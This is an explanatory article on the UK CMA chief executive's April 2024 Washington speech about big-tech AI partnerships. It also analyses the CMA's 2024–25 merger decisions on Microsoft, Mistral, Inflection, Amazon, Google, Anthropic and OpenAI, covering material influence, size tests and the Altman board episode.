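# Sarah Cardell's April 2024 Washington speech on AI foundation-model partnerships, and the UK merger inquiries around it

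## What Cardell said in Washington and how the argument works

On 11 April 2024 Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spoke to competition lawyers in Washington at the American Bar Association's antitrust spring meeting. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* she warned that a few large technology firms could use artificial intelligence to entrench their power in digital markets, partly through a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments. The CMA reviews mergers, enforces competition and consumer law, and can investigate whole markets.

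Cardell spoke about foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and other firms can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best known at the time. These models are in the middle of a value chain. Developers need upstream inputs such as data, expert staff and compute, the computing power that most of them rent from cloud providers. People use the models through downstream products such as search engines and office software.

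The CMA began reviewing these markets in May 2023 and published its first findings that September, with principles it urged firms to follow. By April 2024 there were six principles. Access means developers can keep getting the inputs they need, diversity means many models and types of model survive, and choice means businesses and consumers can decide how to use them. Fair dealing means no anti-competitive bundling or self-preferencing, transparency means users get the right information about risks and limitations, and accountability means developers and deployers are responsible for what their models produce.

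In the speech, Cardell asked whether competition authorities could or should have moved faster against the large digital platforms of the previous 10 to 15 years, and answered "almost certainly 'yes'". Earlier in 2024, in *A transatlantic perspective from the UK's CMA*, she had already acknowledged that authorities had under-enforced merger law in digital markets. With foundation models, she wanted to act before the market settled. She said that when the CMA began its work on them "we were curious", but that now "we have real concerns". Linklaters' *Oops AI did it again* (2024) contrasted these concerns with the September report, in which the CMA had wanted to "guide not force" the market.

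### From market position to market power

The argument starts from the position of the large firms, some of which already hold important inputs for building models and also control the routes by which models reach customers. A chart in the speech placed five firms along this chain from inputs to customers.

| Part of the value chain | Firms present |
|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
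| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Partnerships with model developers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Model release | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile ecosystems | Apple, Google |
| PC operating systems and productivity software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

Google is present at every level except social media, and Microsoft at every level except social media and mobile. But a firm can be present at a level without having market power there, and the CMA's evidence showed plenty of rivalry in model development. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), published five days after the speech, cited a Stanford count of more than 120 new models in about six months, which took the known total past 330. At least 52 of the new models were open-source, so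 other developers could run and modify them. Google and Anthropic claimed to match or beat GPT-4, and the CMA knew of no single data source that every developer needed. The CMA worried that this rivalry might not last, because developers still rented most of their compute from cloud providers and the specialised chips were scarce.

Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of an input or a route to market to shut out rivals. The firm must be able to do this and must also gain by it. A cloud provider that sells only computing loses money whenever it turns a developer away, but it may gain if it also owns a search engine or an office suite that the developer's model might one day displace. Cardell argued that several large firms are in this position because AI could disrupt markets in which they have power, and that they may therefore have the incentive as well as the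 ability to shape the new markets in their own interests.

Partnerships also extend the firms' reach to companies they do not own. When discussing partnerships, the CMA added Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, to the five firms and called the group GAMMAN (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). These firms' strong positions in inputs and distribution may give them leverage when they negotiate with developers. Cardell concluded that the positions, the incentive and the partnerships could together let the firms entrench their existing power or extend it into neighbouring markets. She was describing a risk and did not accuse any firm of having cut off a rival.

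The CMA's reason for acting on a possibility was that a market could tip, meaning that one or a few firms come to dominate it and stay dominant. In *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper published on the day of the speech, the CMA said tipping would be likely in a market with large returns to scale in data, heavy personalisation, or network effects, which make a service better as more people join. It added that not every market for AI products would have these conditions. There was little evidence about one of the most important, the loop in which more users yield more data and so a better model. One firm told the CMA that it could not currently retrain its models on user feedback, and that doing so would be very expensive.

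From this reasoning the CMA drew three linked risks:

- Firms that control compute, data or expertise may restrict access to them, so that challengers cannot build competitive models.
- Firms with popular products may distort the choice of model, for instance by pre-installing their own or making a rival's harder to use.
- Partnerships involving key players may reinforce or extend market power along the chain.

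It also named four factors that would make it more concerned about a partnership. The first is that either party already has power over an input critical to building models. The second is that the models involved are highly capable and have significant potential. The third is that either party has power in markets where firms deploy the models or could do so. The fourth is that one party could gain influence over the other's development or deployment of models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives align.

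None of the four factors is the number of deals a firm has signed.

### What the count of 90 measures

The figure of over 90 was the most quoted part of the speech, but it is a weak measure of influence. The CMA compiled it from public sources, going back to 2019. It included investments with or without an equity stake, and any relationship that either firm publicly called a "partnership" or "collaboration". The partners included model developers, firms that build products on models, suppliers of data and makers of developer tools.

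As a result, the count includes very different kinds of partnership, such as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar backing of OpenAI, Google's agreement to list Mistral's models on its cloud platform, and Meta's deal for data from the picture library Shutterstock. Some of the ties the CMA listed are between members of the group, such as Microsoft's distribution of Meta's Llama 2 model. Most of the 90 did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more, though a smaller stake can still give the investor influence.

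The map that Cardell showed is narrower still. It covers only deals between the six firms and model developers, and the CMA described even that selection as incomplete. Its lines distinguish investments from partnerships but do not show how much money changed hands or what the contracts required. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) is much broader, tracing Google's involvement with more than 6,000 companies. It argues that antitrust authorities have failed to deal with vertical power, meaning power over firms at other stages of a supply chain. Its data make the question of Google's reach harder to dismiss, but each tie still has to be examined before anyone can say what control it gives Google.

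The many links between these firms don't necessarily point towards concentration either. The CMA observed that several of the large firms had often backed the same company. Google and Nvidia both invested in the video start-up Runway, and Microsoft and Nvidia both backed the chatbot developer Inflection. Shared investments could be a sign of common influence, but they could equally allow a start-up to play its backers off against each other.

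### The case that partnerships help competition

Cardell conceded that such partnerships are a normal part of investment in technology, that they may be essential to the success of independent developers, and that each needs judging on its own facts. Training a leading model takes more capital than most start-ups can find elsewhere. According to figures that Gambacorta and Shreeti cite, large technology companies supplied nearly 67% of the capital that generative AI firms raised in 2023. Without that money, there might have been fewer challengers to protect. The figure also shows how heavily the challengers depended on companies they might hope to compete with.

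Some scholars go further than Cardell did in defending the partnerships. *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), defends them as a way for start-ups to obtain capital, infrastructure and distribution, and finds little evidence of harm. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, argues that the deals most likely reflect an efficient division of labour in which platforms supply money and computing and developers supply ideas. Barnett also points out that developers typically deal with several platforms without tying themselves to one. If so, a partnership looks much more like a supply contract than a takeover.

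That depends on what the contracts contain, which the CMA could not learn from its count. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could find out because it has a legal power to demand documents for market studies. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers the three largest partnerships of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. Public reports put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion.

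Much of that money was due to return to the investors as spending on their cloud services. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had committed "billions" to Microsoft's. FTC staff called this circular spending. It limits the investor's risk, and one cloud provider noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of funds. The commitment also makes it harder for the developer to move its business to another cloud provider.

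Besides equity and revenue-sharing rights, the cloud providers in some cases received rights to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own before the model reached its partner's cloud. It also barred the developer from giving its direct customers substantially better models than the partner's customers could get. At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, so a provider that receives this information may compete with the developer that supplies it.

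Two internal documents are evidence on whether such deals add rivals or remove them. In one, a provider described its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build leading models and become a significant player itself, so the partnership may end up creating a competitor. In the other, executives of a cloud provider agreed at a meeting that spending twice on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a partner. That investment seems to have given a well-funded firm a reason not to become a competitor.

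The evidence against Barnett's account is strongest on switching cloud providers. Anthropic had two cloud partners, which fits that account well, but OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. Switching is also slow even when no contract prevents it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still migrating 17 months later. The partnerships may also affect other developers. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. FTC staff linked the shortage of that period partly to the partnerships' heavy demands, but did not establish whether it had continued.

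The developers also gained discounted computing, engineering help and access to business customers on the partners' platforms. FTC staff did not try to weigh these gains against the restrictions, and they stated that their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They also removed names from confidential material, so a reader often cannot tell which partnership a clause belongs to. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the commission's two Republican members, supported publishing part of the work and dissented from the rest. The two commissioners objected to the staff's list of "areas to watch" as speculation, according to Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore's *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025). Their objection has some force against the predictions but much less against the contract terms, which the staff took from the companies' own documents.

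*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) helps to show when such terms would do harm. In its two-period economic model, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its foundation model, and a deployer adapts that foundation model for users. With experience, the deployer learns to adapt it more cheaply. In the second period, a rival developer arrives. If the established developer and the deployer have merged, they gain by eliminating the fee between them. But the merged firm is committed to its own foundation model and may pass up a rival's that is cheaper to adapt. A partnership stops short of a merger, so this result applies only to the extent that the partnership's terms bind the deployer to one foundation model.

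*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) examines a company that sells access to its AI model to application makers while competing against them with its own application. Such a company may have reason to disadvantage these customers in ways other than price. The incentive is weaker where customers can easily switch suppliers, which is increasingly possible with software that routes requests among several models. It is strongest where an application depends deeply on one model. The analysis assumes a single supplier, which simplifies the mechanism but leaves out competition between suppliers that might restrain it.

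The cost of switching is decisive in both models, so they support a narrower claim than Cardell's. Many partnerships are no cause for alarm if developers and their customers can leave, but a few exclusive ones between the strongest cloud providers and the most capable developers could matter a great deal. The Max Planck Institute's *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025) introduces a paper by Josef Drexl and Daria Kim, who likewise see real efficiencies in such alliances alongside a risk to competition in innovation.

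Other authorities shared the CMA's diagnosis. In July 2024 it joined the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC in a statement on competition in generative AI. The statement echoed the CMA's April findings, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). This gave the CMA's warning more political weight, at least until the US administration changed.

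### The promise to use merger control

Cardell said that the CMA would step up its use of merger control to find out which partnerships the law covers and when they harm competition. Its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI had been open since December 2023. She also mentioned the CMA's ongoing investigation of the cloud market, its study of AI chips, and the new powers over digital markets it expected from a bill then before Parliament. She promised to watch for hiring that amounts in practice to buying a company. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft had recruited Inflection's chief executive and other staff.

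The reviews were partly meant to help the CMA learn. Cardell said some arrangements were so complex and opaque that the CMA might be unable to assess them without its merger powers. She said reviews would also show where the legal boundary lay, which would help businesses. Learning is an unusual reason to open merger cases, and it means the CMA could gain useful information even from a case where it decided the law did not apply. It also means firms bear the cost of inquiries into deals that may prove harmless.

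Cardell acknowledged that some partnerships could cause problems and still fall outside merger law, and that firms may have structured some of them to avoid it. She named no examples. The suspicion is plausible, since large companies take legal advice on how to design their deals, but they can also have ordinary commercial reasons for taking a small stake or signing a non-exclusive contract.

When asked about safety and security, Cardell said they were outside the CMA's direct remit but had important connections with competition. AI can automate and spread harm on an industrial scale when something goes wrong, and she was inclined to think that having multiple models, with appropriate safeguards, would help reduce this risk. She offered no evidence for this, and the benefit would depend on the models not sharing the same faults. She also welcomed new safety standards, but noted that the largest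 technology firms were heavily involved in drafting them and said she did not want the standards to block smaller challengers. The CMA's update paper explained that rules so burdensome that only large firms can comply raise barriers for everyone else.

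## When a partnership or a team hire counts as a merger

The CMA can use its merger powers only on a deal that meets the legal definition of a merger, which the Enterprise Act 2002 calls a relevant merger situation. The definition covers some deals in which nobody buys a company. In 2024 it had three conditions, which the CMA set out in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024):

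1. Two or more enterprises cease to be distinct, or will do so if a planned deal goes ahead. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so it need not be a whole company.
2. The deal passes one of two size tests. Under the turnover test, the target's UK turnover must exceed £70 million. Under the share of supply test, the two enterprises must supply or buy the same kind of good or service, account together for at least 25% of it in the UK or a substantial part of the UK, and have a larger share because of the deal.
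3. The CMA is in time. If the deal is already complete, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation, counting from completion or from when the material facts come out, whichever is later. The law allows extensions.

If a deal meets all three conditions, the CMA must still decide whether it is likely to cause a substantial lessening of competition, the harm that would justify blocking a merger or attaching conditions to it. In phase 1, the initial review, a realistic prospect of that harm is enough to send the deal to phase 2, the in-depth investigation. If a deal misses any of the three conditions, the CMA records it as "found not to qualify" and does not rule on harm.

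Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control. UK law recognises three levels of control: a controlling interest, de facto control and material influence, which is the lowest. A firm has material influence if it can materially affect the target's behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that moving from one level to a higher one can also count as a merger. This became the main issue in the Microsoft/OpenAI inquiry.

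### Work that began before the speech

The CMA's mergers intelligence team looks for deals worth investigating, and it was already asking about Microsoft's and Amazon's AI deals when Cardell spoke on 11 April 2024. Microsoft and Mistral, a French model developer, announced their partnership on 26 February, and the CMA asked Microsoft for information three days later. The CMA acted just as quickly after Microsoft announced on 19 March that it had hired Inflection's staff. On 8 April, the CMA sent detailed sets of questions, called enquiry letters, about the Inflection hire and Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

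After the speech, on 24 April, the CMA publicly invited comments on all three deals. It had not yet decided whether any of them fell within the merger rules, according to Reuters' *UK watchdog seeks views on Microsoft's and Amazon's AI partnerships* (2024). SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explained that in this stage, called pre-notification, the CMA gathers what it needs for a formal phase 1 review. Most of the work can happen before that review opens. The CMA opened its formal Mistral review on 16 May and closed it the next day, according to its case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024).

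On 18 April, the CMA also learned through its early questions in the Amazon inquiry that Google had rights to consult with Anthropic's management under a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022. It sent Google an enquiry letter in June. The discovery supports Cardell's argument that some partnerships were too opaque to assess without merger powers.

### Influence through shares and contracts

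Microsoft made a small investment in Mistral, putting €15 million into bonds that would convert into shares at a future funding round. Mistral also signed contracts committing it to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for some of its computing and to offer its main commercial models there. The companies left open the possibility of joint research.

The CMA had little difficulty with the investment. Mistral's valuation was about $2 billion, so the bonds would convert into less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat, no special veto and no power to block shareholder resolutions.

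According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had spent several years testing how small a shareholding could give material influence, and the AI cases let it consider contracts as well. The CMA accepted that an agreement to supply compute or distribute models could be enough, but only if the developer depended on the cloud provider so heavily that the provider could materially influence its commercial policy. Exclusivity that locks the developer in would suggest such influence, as would terms that limit how it can sell its own technology.

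Mistral was not in that position. Azure accounted for a fairly modest part of its contracted compute, and customers could also get its models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, the data company Snowflake and Mistral's own service. Neither contract required Microsoft's consent to Mistral's business decisions. On 17 May the CMA decided that the two enterprises had not ceased to be distinct. Its decision covers the partnership "in its current form", so the CMA could decide differently if the terms change.

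FTC staff found that one contract of the kind that worried the CMA limited a developer's release of new models.

Google's partnership with Anthropic was a harder case. Google had bought Anthropic shares in several rounds and lent it money through notes that could convert into more shares. It supplied Anthropic with compute and distributed its Claude models on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers. It also competed with Anthropic through its own Gemini models and chatbot. The CMA issued its decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), on 19 November and published the full text on 24 December. The CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, so the two enterprises had not ceased to be distinct.

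Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, any future conversion would also give it non-voting shares, and it had no right to a board seat. The CMA also checked the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial interest in the company. As far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees had ever worked at Google.

That left the consultation rights, which let Google advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests would not necessarily align with Google's. The CMA also read a large volume of internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google when setting its commercial policy. The companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters.

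The supply contracts did not change the result. Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. It appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. The CMA said a non-exclusive supplier could still have material influence, but it found no evidence of this in the documents. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, gave the same reason in a LinkedIn post that Computer Weekly quoted, and said the decision "provides greater clarity for businesses and their investors".

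The internal documents are the best evidence for this decision because they concern what Google did with its position as well as what the contracts allowed. The argument based on other investors is weaker. It works if Amazon and Google want different things from Anthropic, but both sell cloud computing and develop their own models, so they might well give the same advice on some questions.

### Size: Amazon and Anthropic

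Amazon's partnership with Anthropic is a good test of how the concerns in the speech relate to the law. Amazon invested $4 billion ($1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024) through two notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS) its primary cloud provider, agreed to build and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and committed to offering its models on Bedrock long-term. Amazon could use the models in its own services, and had the right to consult with Anthropic's management and raise concerns about significant business issues.

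The deal had much of what Cardell's four factors describe:

- **Critical inputs:** AWS is one of the main suppliers of compute, and Amazon designs AI chips too. Whether AWS had market power was then a question for the CMA's separate cloud investigation.
- **Capable models:** Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released while the CMA was examining the deal, outperformed competing models on a wide range of tests.
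- **Power where firms deploy models:** Bedrock gave Amazon a route to business customers. But Amazon was absent from the consumer and office products in Cardell's chart, such as search engines and operating systems, so this factor was weaker.
- **Influence and aligned incentives:** Amazon had consultation rights, a large financial interest and a joint project to develop chips. Against that, it would have no votes, and the cloud and licensing agreements were non-exclusive.

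In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), its decision of 27 September, the CMA found that the deal failed both size tests, so it never had to weigh these features against one another. Anthropic's UK turnover in the last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The CMA also tried various descriptions of what both companies supplied, and various ways of measuring it, but their combined share did not reach 25% on any of them. It did not publish those descriptions.

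Amazon had consistently denied having material influence, and the CMA did not decide whether it had any. The CMA added that consultation rights and the other agreements could in principle contribute to such influence.

The turnover test takes no account of what an investor pays. Amazon could invest $4 billion in Anthropic based on its possible future earnings, but the CMA had to apply the test to what Anthropic had already earned in the UK. This matters most for young companies, which can be important competitors before they have many paying customers. The share of supply test can cover some of their deals, but only where both companies already supply or buy the same kind of goods or services.

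### A team as an enterprise: Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection had built its own models and Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection kept its name, its technology and Pi, appointed a new chief executive and shifted its focus to business customers.

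The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise or only recruited a lot of people. The Supreme Court explained the difference in 2015, in a case about the failed ferry operator SeaFrance. A buyer acquires an enterprise rather than "bare assets" if the assets' previous use together in a business gives it more than it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately on the market. The CMA also looks for economic continuity, meaning that at least part of the old activity carries on under the new owner.

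Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said it needed the licence only to protect the new recruits from being sued for using what they knew. They were working on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, while Inflection still owned Pi and was free to do what it liked with it. In August, Inflection announced new plans for Pi, which Microsoft cited as further evidence that the business had stayed with Inflection.

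In its decision of 4 September 2024, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA took the opposite view. AI models go out of date quickly, so the rights to an existing model are unlikely to keep their value without people who can develop it further. The CMA considered the development team the core of any such business. If Microsoft had hired the same number of engineers from different companies, it would not have gained a group with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, ready to start on Microsoft's products at once.

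How the companies arranged the move also weakened Microsoft's argument that it was ordinary recruitment. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection had agreed to the waiver, and a transition agreement required some of the former staff to help Inflection's new employees. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced this conclusion. It did not need to rely on the access to computing clusters that Microsoft had also gained.

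The most contestable part of this is the CMA's finding of continuity, that the team had carried on Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft even though the product had changed from Pi to Copilot. Much of the evidence came from board papers, project plans and Suleyman's remarks to staff. The CMA removed most of their contents from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but cannot judge how closely the new work resembled the old.

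### How the CMA reached 25%

Inflection also failed the turnover test, so the case depended on the share-of-supply test. For that test, the CMA can choose any reasonable description of goods or services and any suitable measure, and the description need not match a real economic market. It chose visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024, the last full month before the deal.

The data covered 14 chatbots and came from SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates web traffic. ChatGPT had between 60% and 70% of the visits, while Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. This brought the combined share to between 60% and 70%, and Pi added the small increase the test requires. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft and Inflection would have had 10% at most, and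 the CMA would have had no jurisdiction on this measure.

Microsoft objected that the employees it hired had no share of supply, since Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. It also pointed out that the data didn't include visits through mobile apps and that Microsoft itself had picked the 14 chatbots ad hoc. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the enterprise Microsoft had acquired.

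The gaps in the list of websites could hardly have changed the result. To bring a 60% share below 25%, the missing chatbots would have needed more than 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 listed websites combined. The result depended on counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, which the CMA did while its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI was still open.

The same data may help explain why the CMA left the share test open for Google and Anthropic but not for Amazon. In April 2024 Google's Gemini had between 10% and 20% of the visits and Claude had between 5% and 10%, so their combined share could have been above or below the 25% threshold. Amazon had no chatbot on the list.

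### Why the CMA cleared the hire

The deadline was the last of the three conditions. The four months from 19 March would have ended in July, but Microsoft agreed to an extension, and the period also paused for about a month because the companies had failed to comply with the CMA's formal demands for information. The deadline moved to 20 September, and the CMA decided the case 16 days before that.

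After establishing that it had jurisdiction, the CMA considered whether losing Inflection as a competitor would cause harm. If Inflection had put real pressure on Microsoft or OpenAI, losing it could have allowed them to raise prices or lower quality. The CMA examined this possibility first for consumer chatbots and then for foundation models. It did not have to show that Inflection's future products would have succeeded.

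Even so, the evidence on chatbots was weak. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 by UK visits, well behind the ninth. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while many competitors' traffic rose materially. Pi's underlying model did well on standard tests, but Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection and contained no evidence that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. Most competitors knew little about Pi. Several thought other chatbots also had emotional intelligence, and the CMA found competitors could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing.

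Inflection's offer to businesses was at an even earlier stage. It planned to supply companies with adapted versions of its foundation model. The CMA contacted potential customers that had been in talks with Inflection. One had considered testing the model but said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could provide comparable qualities. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either market and cleared the deal.

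The evidence about Pi's position in 2024 is stronger than the evidence about what Inflection might have become. No competitor or customer gave the CMA evidence on whether Inflection could have improved Pi or grown stronger. Two competitors said Inflection's main advantage was its engineers and managers, whom Microsoft had hired. The team could be an enterprise even though it mattered so little to competition, because an enterprise has no minimum size and a team can be valuable to its new employer without having been a competitive threat to it.

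The CMA examined Inflection only as a competing supplier. In Washington, Cardell had warned that wealthy firms might make it impossible for challengers to hire and keep the few people able to build these models. The CMA noted in its Inflection decision that developers were competing hard for skilled staff, but it did not investigate whether the hire would leave other challengers short of such staff.

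| Case | Decision in 2024 | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | 17 May | No material influence | Found not to qualify |
| Microsoft/Inflection | 4 September | Merger under the share of supply test, but no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition | Cleared at phase 1 |
| Amazon/Anthropic | 27 September | Failed both size tests; material influence undecided | Found not to qualify |
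| Alphabet/Anthropic | 19 November | No material influence; share of supply undecided | Found not to qualify |

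## Microsoft and OpenAI, and the line between influence and control

The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, its longest AI inquiry, opened four months before Cardell's speech and closed nearly eleven months after it. In the Mistral and Google cases, the CMA asked whether an investor had gained material influence. In the Microsoft case, it accepted that Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI and asked whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control, the next level.

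The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its decision of 5 March, distinguishes material influence, which lets a company sway another's commercial policy, from de facto control, which lets it determine that policy even without a legal right to do so. There is no "bright line" between the two. Each covers a range, so an investor can have a great deal of material influence without having de facto control.

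### Why the CMA needed a rise in control

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. The CMA's mergers intelligence team did not think the deal worth investigating, because the AI sector was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. On 1 February 2023, shortly after investing another $10 billion, Microsoft sent the team a briefing note on its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

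By then the four-month deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had long passed, and the CMA could have jurisdiction only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. Acting sooner might not have helped much, because OpenAI had no UK products in 2019 and would probably have failed both size tests. An early investor can therefore gain material influence while a start-up is too small for the CMA to review, then deepen the relationship for years without triggering a new review.

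The CMA changed its mind after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Microsoft seemed to play an important part in his return. On 8 December the CMA invited comments on whether the partnership, or any change to it, had created a reviewable merger.

The CMA had several competition concerns. Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models, which many people regarded as the best available, from its rivals in cloud computing and office software. OpenAI was also a potentially important customer for other suppliers of AI computing, and the two companies competed with each other in models and chatbots.

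### The deal

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the decision, which made it the company's largest investor. Its returns were capped, and any profit above the cap went to OpenAI's non-profit parent, which controlled OpenAI's strategy and daily management. Microsoft could not appoint a director to any of the boards. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the right to appoint one to the non-profit's board, but it never did.

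For most of the partnership, OpenAI had to get all its compute from Microsoft, including supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Each company paid the other a share of certain revenues. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

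### Investment, governance and Altman's return

The non-profit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Microsoft said it would hire any of them who wanted to join. On the evening of 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

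The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition and put pressure on the board themselves. Microsoft could comment on the new board through Altman, but the CMA found that its role was not decisive.

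Some messages from that week became public in 2026 through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Altman discussed possible directors with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and two senior colleagues. Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong strong no" to one candidate, whom GeekWire later identified as Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to competitors.

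GeekWire described this as close to a "shadow veto", and it makes Microsoft look more involved than the CMA's published account suggests. But Microsoft did not get the board it wanted. Its president called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, too risky, and Summers joined anyway. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and OpenAI initially chose none of them, though one joined later. Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. The CMA's distinction holds up reasonably well on this evidence, because a company that can block some candidates has influence but is much further from control than one that can choose the board.

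The CMA also looked at how Microsoft had used its funding over a longer period, and found instances in internal documents where Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over the company's commercial policy. It removed the details from the published decision. Testimony in the Musk case gives an idea of how such influence can work. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, said Altman had told her that reaching a $100 million revenue target in 2022 was important for keeping Microsoft's investment. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

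By 2025 Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had clearer limits. Microsoft had gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023, but gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from outside investors and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from banks, so it depended less on Microsoft for money.

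### Compute

Microsoft had a more direct hold over OpenAI through compute. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of the compute supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangements had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the two companies loosened these terms. Microsoft's post *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI* (2025) announced that Microsoft would have a right of first refusal on new capacity instead of exclusivity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft could not meet its needs. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to invest $100 billion initially.

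Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The CMA therefore thought that the changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft but did not end it. It found that, even with these changes, Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

### Intellectual property and commercial freedom

The CMA's third concern was whether Microsoft could decide what OpenAI did with OpenAI's technology. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its own product using OpenAI's API. The CMA removed its description of Microsoft's response, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft stopped the project.

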